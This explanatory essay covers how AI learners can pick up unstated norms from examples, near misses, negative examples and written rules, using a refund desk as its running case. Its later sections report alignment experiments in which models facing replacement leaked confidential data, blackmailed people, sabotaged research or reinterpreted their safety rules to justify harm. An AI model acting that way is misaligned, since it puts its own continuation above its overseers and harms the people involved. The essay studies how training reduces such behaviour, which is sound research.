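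The 24.7% also needs careful interpretation, because the models broke the rule more than a third of the time even when it was stated. A good part of the failure therefore has nothing to do with norms being unstated. As the hints became more explicit, the models more often sacrificed either the goal or the norm to satisfy the other. Without a hint, compliance was 0% in two kinds of task, returning shared objects and washing used dishes. Perhaps the models considered the task finished once they had carried out the instruction. The researchers warn that their norms aren't universal.

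Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), of the data company Labelbox, tested a wider range of unstated requirements in *Implicit Intelligence*. Their AI agents carried out requests on a simulated iPhone and could explore it before acting. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the user and the colleague can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The phone is set to stereo with the balance pushed to the right, so connecting the AirPods isn't enough. To pass, the agent also has to switch to mono, centre the balance and make sure that the podcast is still playing. Other scenarios involve files that a user would never want deleted, or internal remarks about pricing in an email thread about to go to a supplier.

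The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of the 205 scenarios, and the weakest did so in 4.9%. In the scenarios about privacy and security, GPT-5.2-pro met every requirement 47.8% of the time. On average, it met 72.7% of the requirements in a scenario.

These rates don't measure how often ordinary requests go wrong. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model had failed it and at least one had passed, which excluded the easy scenarios that every model passed. They also didn't let the agents ask the user anything, although asking is often the right response to an unclear request.

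In 156 partly successful attempts, the agent could have found out what it needed. A recurring problem was that it acted without looking, for example without checking the calendar for a conflict. In other attempts, it switched on the main feature but missed the settings that feature depended on, or changed something without considering whether the change should be temporary. Longer thinking added only about 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and nothing for other models.

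The best models are now ahead of all those tested in these two benchmarks and would probably score higher, but newer models haven't always done better. On *Implicit Intelligence*, GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, while its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 passed 20.5% and 33.7%.

Neither benchmark gave the models any demonstrations, so both measure what the prior achieves alone. A few good examples might raise the scores as the broad category did, by making the model check for a certain kind of problem. That may be the main use of the fourth and fifth of the better refund emails, where the agent refuses to pay the sister and declines to tell the husband anything. A model hardly needs to learn that customers' travel is private, but it does need to recognize that this applies to an email from a worried husband.

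### Shared norms and local ones

Noticing helps only with norms that the model could have known. Many of the refund desk's norms are not like that.

| Question at the refund desk | Could wide reading supply the answer? |
|---|---|
| May a stranger find out whether a customer travelled? | Mostly, since norms about privacy are widely shared |
| May a refund go to another account? | Partly; it is a familiar fraud risk, but some companies might allow it after a check |
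| Does the desk waive the fee after a death? | No; companies differ |
| How large is the fee? | No; the company chose £30 |
| Does the death of a former spouse count? | No; the company may not have decided |

Two travel companies could provide the same five example replies even though one waives the fee after a bereavement and the other doesn't. A model that has only these replies has the same information at both companies, so it has to treat the widow the same way at both and will be wrong at one. A larger model would have the same problem. If 70% of all travel companies waived the fee, the best possible guess would be right for 70% of them, and only evidence about the particular company could improve on that.

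Hart's boy would have the same problem at his friend's synagogue. The better he understood how to behave in church, the more confidently he might take off his hat, though men usually keep their heads covered in a synagogue.

The company therefore needs to know which of its norms an informed outsider would get right. An easy way to find out is to give the awkward emails to a model, or to a few people from other companies, without any examples. Where their replies agree with the desk's, the company can use its examples for something else. The emails should look like ordinary ones, because asking a model whether it is acceptable to tell a husband about his wife's flight hints that a norm applies. *NormAct* suggests that a model may do much better with such a hint than it would during routine work.

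The company has to decide what the learner should assume about the gaps that remain after this, and it can choose different closure principles for different kinds of case. Suppose a needless refusal costs the desk about £5 in annoyance and extra work, and a forbidden payment costs about £500. Allowing a payment then makes sense only if the chance that it is forbidden is below about 1%. If a forbidden turn of phrase also costs £5, the learner can use a phrase whenever it is more likely than not to be allowed.

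So the desk could apply residual prohibition to money and personal information, and natural liberty to wording, greetings and helpful extras such as a hotel's opening hours. The learner can pass new cases involving money or personal information to a colleague rather than simply refuse them, which would spare the widow a wrong answer or a long silence.

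## Adding examples of what not to do

So far the company has shown its learner only good replies, including some in which the agent refuses a request. It could also add negative examples, which are replies the desk would reject, labelled as unacceptable. These would give the learner evidence that a guess is too broad, which Gold's learner lacked. How much a learner gains from a negative example depends on how closely the example resembles an acceptable reply, and some learners copy the mistake instead of avoiding it.

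### Winston's near miss

The computer scientist Patrick Winston argued for using near misses in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970). A near miss is a negative example that differs from an acceptable example in a single respect that matters.

In his 2010 lecture *Learning*, Winston explained the idea with a toy arch made of two upright blocks and a third lying across them. A Martian who saw this arch would get a general idea of arches without knowing which details mattered. The teacher then shows the Martian the same three blocks with the uprights no longer supporting the top one, and says this is not an arch. Only the support has changed, so Winston's program turns "supports" into "must support". Next, the teacher pushes the uprights together and says this isn't an arch either, and the program adds "must not touch".

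In Winston's scheme, acceptable examples always broaden the program's description, whereas near misses always narrow it. For example, an arch with a red top shows that the top doesn't have to be white, so the program loosens its description. If a learner of this kind saw only good refund replies, it could only become more permissive.

The method depends on describing the right details. Winston's program ignored the blocks' height and surface marks, so a near miss that was also slightly taller would still differ in only one way. Winston added that a teacher needs to know what the student already understands, because a student learns most from a mistake they are almost ready to understand.

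### Counting the rules that remain

Suppose an acceptable refund reply has six features. It greets the customer by first name, has at most four sentences, deducts the fee, refunds the card the customer used, gives an arrival date and goes out the same day. If the learner assumes that each feature is either required or irrelevant, 2⁶ = 64 rules fit this one reply, ranging from "nothing is required" to "all six are required".

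Now the company shows the learner a near miss, the same reply except that the money goes to a different account. Only the rules that require the original card explain why this is unacceptable, so 32 remain. If the company had instead shown a reply that got all six features wrong, every rule except "nothing is required" would explain the rejection, and 63 would remain.

If a new reply changes *k* features, 2⁶⁻ᵏ of the 64 rules require none of them. The learner can discard those rules if the expert rejects the reply, or all the others if the expert accepts it.

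| Features changed | Rules left if the expert rejects the reply | Rules left if the expert accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 2 | 48 | 16 |
| 3 | 56 | 8 |
| 6 | 63 | 1 |

Bad examples should therefore differ from the original as little as possible, and good ones as much as possible. If the desk requires only the fee and the original card, three more replies are enough to identify the rule. Two bad replies, one that changes only the fee and one that changes only the card, reduce the 64 possible rules to 16. An acceptable reply that changes the other four features then leaves one.

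This efficiency depends on the learner's assumption about what rules look like. If any combination of the six features could be acceptable or unacceptable, there would be 2⁶⁴ possible rules. Each new combination would rule out half of the remaining rules, whether or not it was a near miss. "Deduct the fee except after a death" isn't among the 64 rules, so the learner would need to consider rules with exceptions to learn it.

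### Near misses for the refund desk

The better set of examples includes a customer who asks for her refund to go to her sister's account. The obvious near miss is a reply that agrees to this but is otherwise the same as the correct one. But the sister's account differs from the right one both because it wasn't used to pay for the flight and because it belongs to someone else. A learner might therefore conclude that the customer can use any account of her own, and two more examples would settle whether she can.

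| The customer's email | The reply | Acceptable? | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the refund to go to her sister's account | Refunds the fare, less the fee, to the sister's account | No | The customer can't choose just any account |
| Asks for the refund to go to her own new account | Refunds the fare, less the fee, to the new account | No | Owning the account isn't enough |
| Cancels a flight that her sister's card paid for | Refunds the fare, less the fee, to the sister's card | Yes | The money goes to the card that paid, whoever owns it |

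The third example is as useful as the other two. Without it, a learner that had seen two refusals might become suspicious of sisters.

### Training a model on wrong answers

In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) measured how much training on wrong answers adds to training on right ones. They fine-tuned two versions of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. Their system combines the two to answer multiple-choice questions. It takes the logarithm of each option's probability according to the first version, subtracts the logarithm according to the second, and picks the option with the highest result.

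The questions came from ARC, a set of school science questions. Increasing the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 raised accuracy by nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the number of right answers added less than one point on average. With the full training set of 6,615 questions, the system scored 81%, compared with 66% for a model trained only on right answers and 60% for one with no fine-tuning.

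Plausible wrong answers helped most, as Winston would have expected. For example, if the question is which substance is a compound, the right answer is table salt and a plausible wrong answer is salt water. Training on right answers made them more probable but barely lowered the probability of plausible wrong ones. Adding examples of wrong answers corrected this weakness.

Even absurd wrong answers, such as "is playing the piano", raised accuracy to 70%. So some of the gain may come from the subtraction itself, which could penalise phrases that are likely regardless of the question.

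The refund desk shouldn't expect the same improvement, because accuracy jumped between 64 and 256 wrong answers, far more than the handful an agent might write in an afternoon. Hamdan and Yuret also point out that a few hundred wrong answers can't have taught the model much science. They think it had already learned the right answers, and that the training helped it separate them from plausible alternatives. But a model can't have already learned whether this company waives its fee after a bereavement.

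The system also has trouble writing text, because its two halves only score answers that already exist. The company could still use something similar to choose among several draft replies.

### Robots that learn from failed attempts

Engineers who teach robots by demonstration usually throw away the failed attempts. *Donut as I do* (Grollman and Billard, 2011) used them as examples of what not to do. The robot had to avoid repeating the failures but still stay close to them, because someone who tries to do a task and fails has probably come close to succeeding.

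A robot that learns from successes can fit a bell curve to the speeds people used at each point in a movement, then choose the speed in the middle. For failures, Grollman and Billard used a curve with a dip in the middle:

new curve = 2 × wide bell curve − narrow bell curve

Suppose the failed attempts centre on a speed of 10, and the two bell curves have standard deviations of 2 and 1. The new curve is zero at 10 and peaks at about 8.1 and 11.9, so the robot would try one of those speeds next.

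In *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2011), Grollman and Billard assume that people attempting the task try to correct their failures. If all the attempts agree on part of the movement, that part is probably right, so the robot copies it. Where the attempts vary, people were probably still working out what to do, so the robot explores more widely.

The method worked well on two simple tasks. After watching two failed attempts, and without a score for how close it was getting, the robot took an average of 4.2 tries to stand a foam block on its end and 6.7 to launch a ball into a basket. *Robot Learning from Failed Demonstrations* (2012), which reports these results, also describes harder simulated tasks with up to four settings to choose. On those tasks, searching around the person's last attempt worked best overall. On one difficult task, Grollman and Billard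 compared a search spread over the whole area of a person's attempts with the same search steered away from each failure. Steering away cut the search from 446 tries to 135 with one person's data, but lengthened it from 13,000 to about 274,000 with another's.

In *Learning from Failed Demonstrations in Unreliable Systems*, Rai, de Chambrier and Billard had more success with a later version, which they used to teach a robot to play ping pong. The robot learned faster from people's failed attempts than from a random strategy.

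Assuming that shared behaviour is correct would be dangerous at the refund desk. If two trainees both wrongly send money to the sister's account but word their replies differently, a learner using this method would copy the payment and experiment with the wording. The learner needs some successes to compare with the failures.

In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues used a form of inverse reinforcement learning that combines demonstrations labelled as successes with others labelled as failures. It looks for a reward function that leads the learner to behave like the successes and unlike the failures. Xie, Li and colleagues also use both kinds of demonstration in *Learning Virtual Grasp with Failed Demonstrations via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They turn the failures into inequalities that the reward must satisfy, similar to those that Brown and Niekum's teaching algorithm collects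 from good demonstrations. If the learner had a correct refund to compare with the trainees' two replies, it could infer that the payment was the problem.

### Wrong answers in a prompt

The easiest way to give a language model a negative example is to put it in the prompt. *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context* (Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues, 2025) tested this with seven models on four sets of maths problems. Each prompt contained eight worked examples. Some prompts had only right answers, some had a wrong answer followed by the right one, and some also explained the mistake.

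The models solved new problems, corrected wrong solutions and judged whether solutions were right. Showing both right and wrong answers, without an explanation, beat showing only right answers in 85% of the combinations of model, problem set and task. The gain in solving new problems was small, averaging 1.6 percentage points. Prompts with both kinds of answer are longer, so the researchers also tried 14 right answers instead of eight to make up the difference in length. Showing both kinds still did better in over 80% of cases.

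In *Failures Are the Stepping Stones to Success*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2025) got a much less encouraging result with GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model. They gave it one good example and one bad one, and told it to avoid the bad one's mistakes. On seven reasoning datasets, this prompt never did better than two good examples chosen for their similarity to the new question, and it did worse on four. It did worse than two randomly chosen good examples on all seven.

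The studies used different models and numbers of examples, but how they paired good and bad examples may matter more. Alazraki and colleagues put a right and a wrong answer to the same question side by side, so the model could compare them directly. Liang and colleagues took their good and bad examples from different questions, so the model had to infer what was wrong with the bad one. The result from Liang and colleagues is therefore weak evidence against near misses.

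Liang and colleagues had more success when they kept the mistakes out of the prompt. They found questions the model had got wrong that were similar to the new one, then showed it good answers to questions like those. On a task about joining the last letters of words, accuracy was 83.3%, compared with 67.7% with the two most similar good examples. The refund desk could likewise find out which emails the learner handles badly and add good replies to similar ones.

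A negative example also puts the forbidden words in front of the model, which can backfire. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) asked a small Qwen model for one-word answers but banned the obvious word, for instance asking it to name the capital of France without saying "Paris". The model still used the banned word in 5% of its answers when it had been unlikely to use that word without the ban, and in 44% when it had been very likely to.

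In 27% of the prompts where the model's most probable answer broke the ban, the ban had made the forbidden word more likely. More often, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not by enough. This was a harsh test, because the model had to avoid the natural answer and had no example of a good alternative. Showing a near miss beside a correct reply does provide an alternative, and larger models may well follow such bans better. But the pattern is worrying for a desk whose most important prohibitions cover things a helpful model tends to do.

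### Warnings that teach the mistake

Fine-tuning on bad examples is riskier. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on a mix of clean code and code with security flaws. In one version, the flawed code carried warnings such as "DO NOT USE".

| Fine-tuning data | Outputs with the security flaws |
|---|---|
| None | 16.7% |
| Flawed code with no warning | 83.3% |
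| Flawed code with a warning | 76.7% |
| Descriptions of the flaws, without the code | 33.3% |
| Only clean code | 10.0% |

The difference between training on flawed code with a warning and without one wasn't statistically significant. The model trained on warnings also put a warning in every output, so it had learned to write "DO NOT USE" and then the bad code. This makes sense because ordinary fine-tuning is behaviour cloning, which rewards the model for reproducing all of the text, including the warning.

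The experiment used a model with only three billion parameters, but a similar effect appears with facts. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on documents that flagged a claim as false, such as that the singer Ed Sheeran had won the Olympic 100 metres, and the models came to treat the claim as true. According to the news report *LLMs believe false statements even after explicit warnings that they're false*, this happened even when the documents repeated the denial many times. Specific corrections, such as naming the real winner, lowered the average rate of false belief to 39.9%. The effect also occurred with documents written as warnings.

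The wording of the denial may matter. In small follow-up experiments posted on the forum LessWrong, gabeorosan found that simply stating that a document was false had little effect on models. They were less likely to treat the document as true if it came with a denial from a credible expert or the name of a known fiction author.

A company that wants to fine-tune on near misses should therefore use a method that treats good and bad replies differently. Direct preference optimisation, for example, trains a model on pairs of replies and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. However, Enkhbayar cites earlier work suggesting that models can still pick up unwanted behaviour from the rejected replies. The company could also put the bad draft in the model's input and train the model only to write the correction. If neither method is possible, the company should fine-tune on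 good replies alone and keep the near misses for the prompt or for testing.

### Who should write the bad replies

Learners' mistakes are a better source of violations than what experts invent, because the worst violations don't occur to experts. The company could give a pile of emails to new employees, or to a model that hasn't seen any examples, and have an agent mark the replies that the desk would reject. Alazraki and colleagues similarly got their wrong answers from older and weaker models.

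The agent should then correct each bad reply with as few changes as possible, so that the two versions form a pair. If a reply has three faults, the agent can fix two and use the version that still has one fault as the near miss. The complaints file will also contain some real mistakes, but only those that customers noticed.

The company also has to decide whether to explain what is wrong with each bad reply. Alazraki and colleagues found that leaving out the explanation worked better in 88% of cases. But they studied maths, where a model that can do arithmetic can find the mistake by comparing the wrong answer with the right one. Arithmetic doesn't help it work out whether the desk objects to the sister or to the account.

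A short label such as "wrong account" would help here. In the counting example, a bad reply that changes three features leaves 56 possible rules, but naming the feature at fault reduces that to 32, the same as a near miss. So labels matter most when the company can't produce a pair of replies that differ in only one feature. They should name the fault precisely, since a learner told "wrong person" would learn the wrong rule.

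Finally, a learner shown a list of violations may conclude that everything else is allowed, as adults did in the barn experiments. Adding good replies may not prevent this. The company should tell the learner that the bad replies are only a sample and explain what to do about cases they don't cover.

### Norms that nobody has thought of

People can deliberately write a near miss only for a norm they already have in mind. The 64 rules in the counting example came from a list of six features, which left out who sent the email. If the desk may also require that the person asking is the customer, there are 128 possible rules, and the three extra replies that singled out one of the original 64 would now leave two. Those two differ only in what the learner may tell a customer's husband, so more near misses about fees and accounts would not show which one is right.

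Collecting learners' mistakes can partly solve this problem. An agent who would never think of telling a husband about his wife's flight will probably object to a draft that does. But the agent will see such a draft only if the pile includes an email from someone other than the customer.

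## Adding stated rules and the reasons for them

The travel company could also tell the learner its norms. When it knows a norm, one sentence seems to replace a great many examples. Writing "waive the fee when a customer cancels because of a death" takes a few seconds, while the company would have to copy out 149 random emails for a 95% chance of including even one bereavement. But written rules have unclear edges, as Hart's ban on vehicles in the park does, and nobody can write down a norm that hasn't occurred to them.

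### What a description is worth in examples

In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) worked out how many extra demonstrations a learner without a description would need to predict as well as a learner with one.

The setting is linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus some random noise. Suppose another travel company calculates its cancellation fee from five inputs, such as the price of the trip and the number of days until departure. The learner has to find the five weights. Each demonstration is one booking and its fee, which varies a little because the agents round differently. A description gives an estimate of all five weights.

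Let *d* be the number of weights and *c* the description's precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its errors. A description with a *c* of 100 is typically off by about 0.1 on each weight, while the noise in each demonstration is about 1. If the learner knows little else about the task, a reliable description is worth about

*c* + *d* + 1 demonstrations

With only the description, the average squared error of the learner's predictions is *d*/*c*. With *t* demonstrations and no description, it is *d*/(*t* − *d* − 1). The two errors are equal when *t* is *c* + *d* + 1. Most of that total is *c*, because each demonstration adds about one unit of precision. The learner needs the other *d* + 1 because random examples reveal more about some weights than others.

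With five weights and a *c* of 100, the description is worth about 106 demonstrations. Once the learner has seen 100 demonstrations, it is worth about 103 additional ones.

A description that covers only three of the five weights is worth just 3.2 demonstrations at the start, because the two missing weights cause nearly all the error. After 100 demonstrations have taught the learner the two missing weights, the description is worth 44. This is encouraging for the refund desk, whose written rules will always be incomplete. A few exact rules may look useless at first but become valuable once examples have taught the learner how to write an ordinary reply.

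### When the description may be wrong

The company may also give the learner the wrong instructions, such as last year's rules or another desk's. Nguyen and colleagues found that even a 10% chance of wrong instructions destroys most of a precise description's value before the learner has seen any demonstrations, while a vague description loses much less.

| Chance that the description is about the right task | Worth with a precision of 1 | Worth with a precision of 100 |
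|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.9 demonstrations | 106 demonstrations |
| 90% | 4.1 demonstrations | 4.7 demonstrations |

In this example, a learner with neither a description nor demonstrations has an average squared error of 50. A precise description that is certain to be relevant reduces this to 0.05. But if one description in ten is about an unrelated task, a learner that trusts them all has an error of about 100 in those cases, twice what it would have with no description. Those cases alone bring its overall average to about 10. The best possible learner moves its estimates only 90% of the way towards the description, which lowers the average to 9.5.

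Adding more detail to the description can't help much, because it only improves predictions that were already good. If the learner knows almost nothing else, any description is worth at most *p*²*d* demonstrations, where *p* is the chance that it is about the right task and *d* is the number of weights. With a *p* of 0.9 and five weights, that is about four demonstrations. The limit is slightly higher in the table because the learner there starts with a rough idea of the weights.

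Demonstrations raise this limit by showing whether the description fits. After 100 demonstrations, the precise description with a 90% chance of being relevant is worth another 83.5 demonstrations. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest giving demonstrations alongside any instruction that might be wrong.

That is good advice, but the refund desk needs to choose those examples carefully. In linear regression, every demonstration gives some evidence about the weights, but a hundred ordinary refunds would show only that the company's guide is roughly right about fees and cards, not whether the bereavement waiver is still in force. Only an email about a bereavement can show that, so the company should include one even if it has written the waiver down. The analysis also treats a description as either entirely relevant or entirely irrelevant, whereas an old rule sheet is usually wrong about one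 or two things.

Making the instructions more trustworthy may be easier than adding examples. In the table, raising the chance of relevance from 90% to 100% makes the precise description more than 20 times as valuable. The company could date its rules, name the desk they apply to and delete old versions.

### Whether models use what they are told

These calculations assume an ideal learner, and real models can fall short of that standard. Nguyen and colleagues gave six language models a list of numbers and asked them to predict the next one. Some prompts also described the average that the numbers varied around and said how precise that description was. The most precise description helped an ideal learner as much as 34.6 demonstrations would. When the models answered without reasoning first, none got a third of this benefit. With reasoning, four of the six predicted almost as well as the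 ideal learner.

Reasoning also helped when the prompt gave the description a 10% chance of being wrong. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained about as much from the description as from five demonstrations, which matched an ideal learner, but without it they gained only about as much as from one. These prompts stated the precision and reliability as numbers, which a refund guide wouldn't do, so the results may not carry over directly. Still, a company that turns off reasoning to save money should check whether the model gives the company's rules enough weight.

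For the strongest models, a written rule isn't always better than a clear demonstration. When Liu and colleagues tested models on made-up rules for using a computer, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did about equally well with written rules and recordings. The four weaker models succeeded about six percentage points more often with written rules.

A model could also know the rule and still fail to complete the task under it. After watching a recording, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 97.3% of multiple-choice questions about the rule but succeeded in only 57.7% of the tasks. Many of the tasks were long and could fail for other reasons. A refund is simpler, but a learner could still recite the rule about accounts and then miss the new account number at the bottom of a friendly email.

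### Training a model on rules

A company that fine-tunes a model could put its rules in the training data instead of in the prompt. But a model trained on the sentence "waive the fee after a death" mostly learns to produce that sentence. In *Programming by Backprop*, Cook, Sapora and colleagues (2025) studied how to get a model to act on instructions in its training data.

Researchers invented short computer programs that turned one number into another, and trained models on the code. Models trained on the code alone rarely learned to work out what the programs would produce. So the researchers first trained them on both the code and worked examples for 100 other programs, to teach them how code relates to results. Qwen3-14B then got 37% of answers right for new programs when its training had included only their code. A single piece of code taught it about as much as up to 100 worked examples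 did.

The result is less impressive for a refund desk, which probably doesn't have 100 other rules with worked examples to prepare the model. Putting the instructions in the prompt was also more reliable, and the models learned better from code than from the same instructions in English.

Cook and colleagues taught GPT-4o new ciphers that replace each letter with the one a set number of places along the alphabet. When some shifts were much more common than others in the examples, the model did worse on the rarer ones. Training on the ciphers' program code made it more consistent across shifts, and combining the code with the unbalanced examples worked best. This is the most useful finding for the desk because refund archives are unbalanced too, with about 98% of the replies deducting the fee.

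However, stating the rule every time could limit how well a learner comes to infer rules from examples. In *Watch and Learn*, Shabtay, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained models to infer rules from example images. When the training data left the rules unstated, accuracy rose by an average of 8 to 18 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the rules to the same data sharply reduced the gain, apparently because the models could succeed without studying the images. This matters more if agents will later want to teach the learner new norms by example than if the learner only has to follow a fixed guide.

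### Documents that settle what the examples mean

AI developers have the refund desk's problem on a much larger scale. They write a long document about how a model should behave, which OpenAI calls a Model Spec and Anthropic calls a constitution, and then fine-tune the model on conversations that demonstrate that behavior. The conversations can't cover every situation, and they are often consistent with several different aims.

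In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) added a stage before this fine-tuning. They used AI to write many varied documents discussing the spec, then trained the model on them as if they were ordinary text, so that the model would learn what the spec requires, and why, before it saw any demonstrations.

In the first experiment, two copies of a small Llama model were trained on different documents and then on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's to a liking for American culture. After training, the first copy also preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

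Both explanations fit the cheese conversations equally well, just as several reward functions fit the five refund replies. The documents changed the model's prior, and the prior determined what it learned from the examples.

A more serious test put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The models came across evidence that the company might replace them, and could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations in which the assistant followed the spec.

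| Training | Harmful choices, Qwen2.5-32B | Harmful choices, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written-out reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The documents also reduced the number of examples needed for a given result by a factor of 10 to 60. With enough examples that included reasoning, though, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. Both versions then made almost no harmful choices, so the test could no longer show a difference between them.

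### Rules with reasons or with more rules

Li and colleagues also compared three versions of a spec built on the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one also explained the reasons for them, and one divided them into many detailed subrules. The last two were equally long, so any difference between them couldn't come from length alone.

Adding either reasons or subrules to the rules led to fewer harmful choices than the rules alone. Reasons were better than subrules at preventing "policy misuse," in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify doing harm.

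| Version of the spec | Policy misuse, Qwen2.5-32B | Policy misuse, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Policy misuse at the refund desk might mean deciding that the company's promise of quick refunds justifies sending the money to the sister's account. A learner that knew the rule was there to stop thieves would be less likely to reason this way. It could also apply the rule to new kinds of cases, while subrules cover only the cases someone has thought of.

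But a learner who knows why the company charges a fee still can't work out that it is £30, or whether the death of a dog justifies waiving it. The company needs to state subrules for those details. A learner who knows the reason for a rule may also judge when that reason applies, and might decide that a particular customer obviously isn't a thief. For rules about money, the company should say outright that a convincing story doesn't create an exception.

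### Putting the reasons into the examples

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) found in *Teaching Claude Why* that adding reasons can make demonstrations far more effective. They wanted to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from behaving badly in fictional dilemmas, where it sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime.

They began with about 10,000 examples in which the assistant resisted a similar temptation. This helped surprisingly little. They then generated new examples with instructions that told the assistant to think carefully about ethics, for instance by respecting rules and being open about its uncertainty. In these examples, the assistant still did the right thing but was more likely to discuss why. They removed the instructions before training, so the model saw only the responses.

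| Additional training | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of right conduct | 15% |
| Similar examples that also gave good reasons | About 3% |
| Nearly three times as much of this material | About 1% |
| A far smaller set of conversations giving ethical advice | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewrite | 19% |

In the advice conversations, the user, rather than the assistant, faced a dilemma, and the assistant helped them think it through. This set was about 1/28 the size of the largest set of dilemmas and looked much less like the tests. It also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the tests. The model almost never blackmailed anyone in those tests, but it misbehaved much more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

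To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. Without the rewrite, the conversations were almost useless (last row of the table), so discussing an ethical problem wasn't enough. The rewritten answers may have given better reasons, but they may also have been better advice in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching ethical reasoning made the difference, but acknowledge that they don't fully understand why their methods work.

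They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, which lowered its rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning, where a model tries things and is rewarded for good results.

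The refund desk could adopt the easiest part of this. The example in which the agent refuses to pay the sister could include a note that the desk refunds only the original card because someone else may be writing from the customer's mailbox. The note should be separate from the reply so that the learner doesn't copy it into emails to customers.

### What 164 examples undid

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, looked for the limits of training on documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk can either follow a charter, which has rules about crews' qualifications and whose turn it is, or choose the cheapest crew.

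The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price led to the same crew. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. A copy trained on documents about thrifty clerks chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. So far, the results matched those of the cheese experiment.

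The researchers then changed 164 of the 8,192 examples so that the clerk broke the charter to save money. The model's rate of following the charter fell from 90% to 13%. The researchers also ran the same tests on a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B, and on copies of both models that hadn't seen the charter documents.

| Fine-tuning examples | GLM, no charter documents | GLM, charter documents | Gemma, no charter documents | Gemma, charter documents |
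|---|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both aims | 37% | 90% | 43% | 75% |
| 164 favour the charter | 77% | 92% | 85% | 91% |
| 164 favour the lowest price | 5% | 13% | 10% | 5% |

Only the 164 examples, 2% of the total, revealed what the clerk cared about. The other 8,028 fitted both aims, so they couldn't count against the 164. A learner that picked the aim that best explained all the examples would also have chosen price. In this test, millions of words about the charter didn't outweigh a small amount of direct evidence from the clerk's behaviour.

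The refund desk could have the same problem. About 2% of its emails concern a bereavement, so an archive of 8,192 replies would contain about 164 to such emails. If the agents had forgotten the waiver in those replies, the archive would look just like the altered training set. A model fine-tuned on it might well charge bereaved customers, even if it had first trained on documents explaining that the desk never charges them.

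The table's middle row is more encouraging. With no charter documents, 164 examples that favoured the charter raised compliance from 37% to 77% in one model and from 43% to 85% in the other. If the company corrects the bereavement replies, that small part of the archive will support the written rule.

### Rules that no example showed

Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach a rule that the fine-tuning examples never show. The charter has seven rules that can decide which crew goes, but only five of them affected the choices in the examples. One of the two missing rules bars a crew that has already completed three voyages that week. The other breaks certain ties in favour of the crew with more recorded deferrals that quarter. This time the clerk followed the charter in every example, even when it cost more.

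Both models learned the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without the charter documents. GLM-4.5-Air followed the two rules that were not demonstrated 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. Gemma 3 27B followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without.

Even this partial success depended partly on worked cases of a clerk applying a rule, which about half the charter documents included. When the researchers replaced the worked cases for the two missing rules with further discussion of those rules, both models followed those rules less often. In another experiment, they fine-tuned a smaller Gemma model on examples that fitted both aims. It followed the charter in 65% of conflicts with the worked cases, 37% with the worked cases for all seven rules removed, and 22% with no charter documents.

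Training a model on examples of some rules can weaken its use of others. Baines and colleagues invented a version of Python with eight unusual rules and trained three models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only four of the rules. On problems designed to call for the other four, the largest model's use of them fell from 75% to 50%, and the smallest model's fell from 48% to 9%. The models may have learned from the programs that good code doesn't use those rules, or they may have forgotten them.

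If the same thing happens with refunds, fine-tuning a model on five routine replies could make it less likely to apply a waiver it had already learned. The company should therefore include at least one example of every important written rule.

### Why the studies disagree

Li's and Kutasov's teams report large benefits from documents and reasons, while Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to rely on such documents for the hardest problems in AI alignment. The teams disagree partly because they tested different things.

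Baines and colleagues repeated some of Li and colleagues' experiments as closely as they could. Using the cheese conversations, they tested both sets of documents on six models to see whether combining documents with examples did more than the two did separately. It clearly did in six of the twelve comparisons, and the effects were small and inconsistent. This is a good reason not to rely too heavily on the original cheese result, which came from a single small model.

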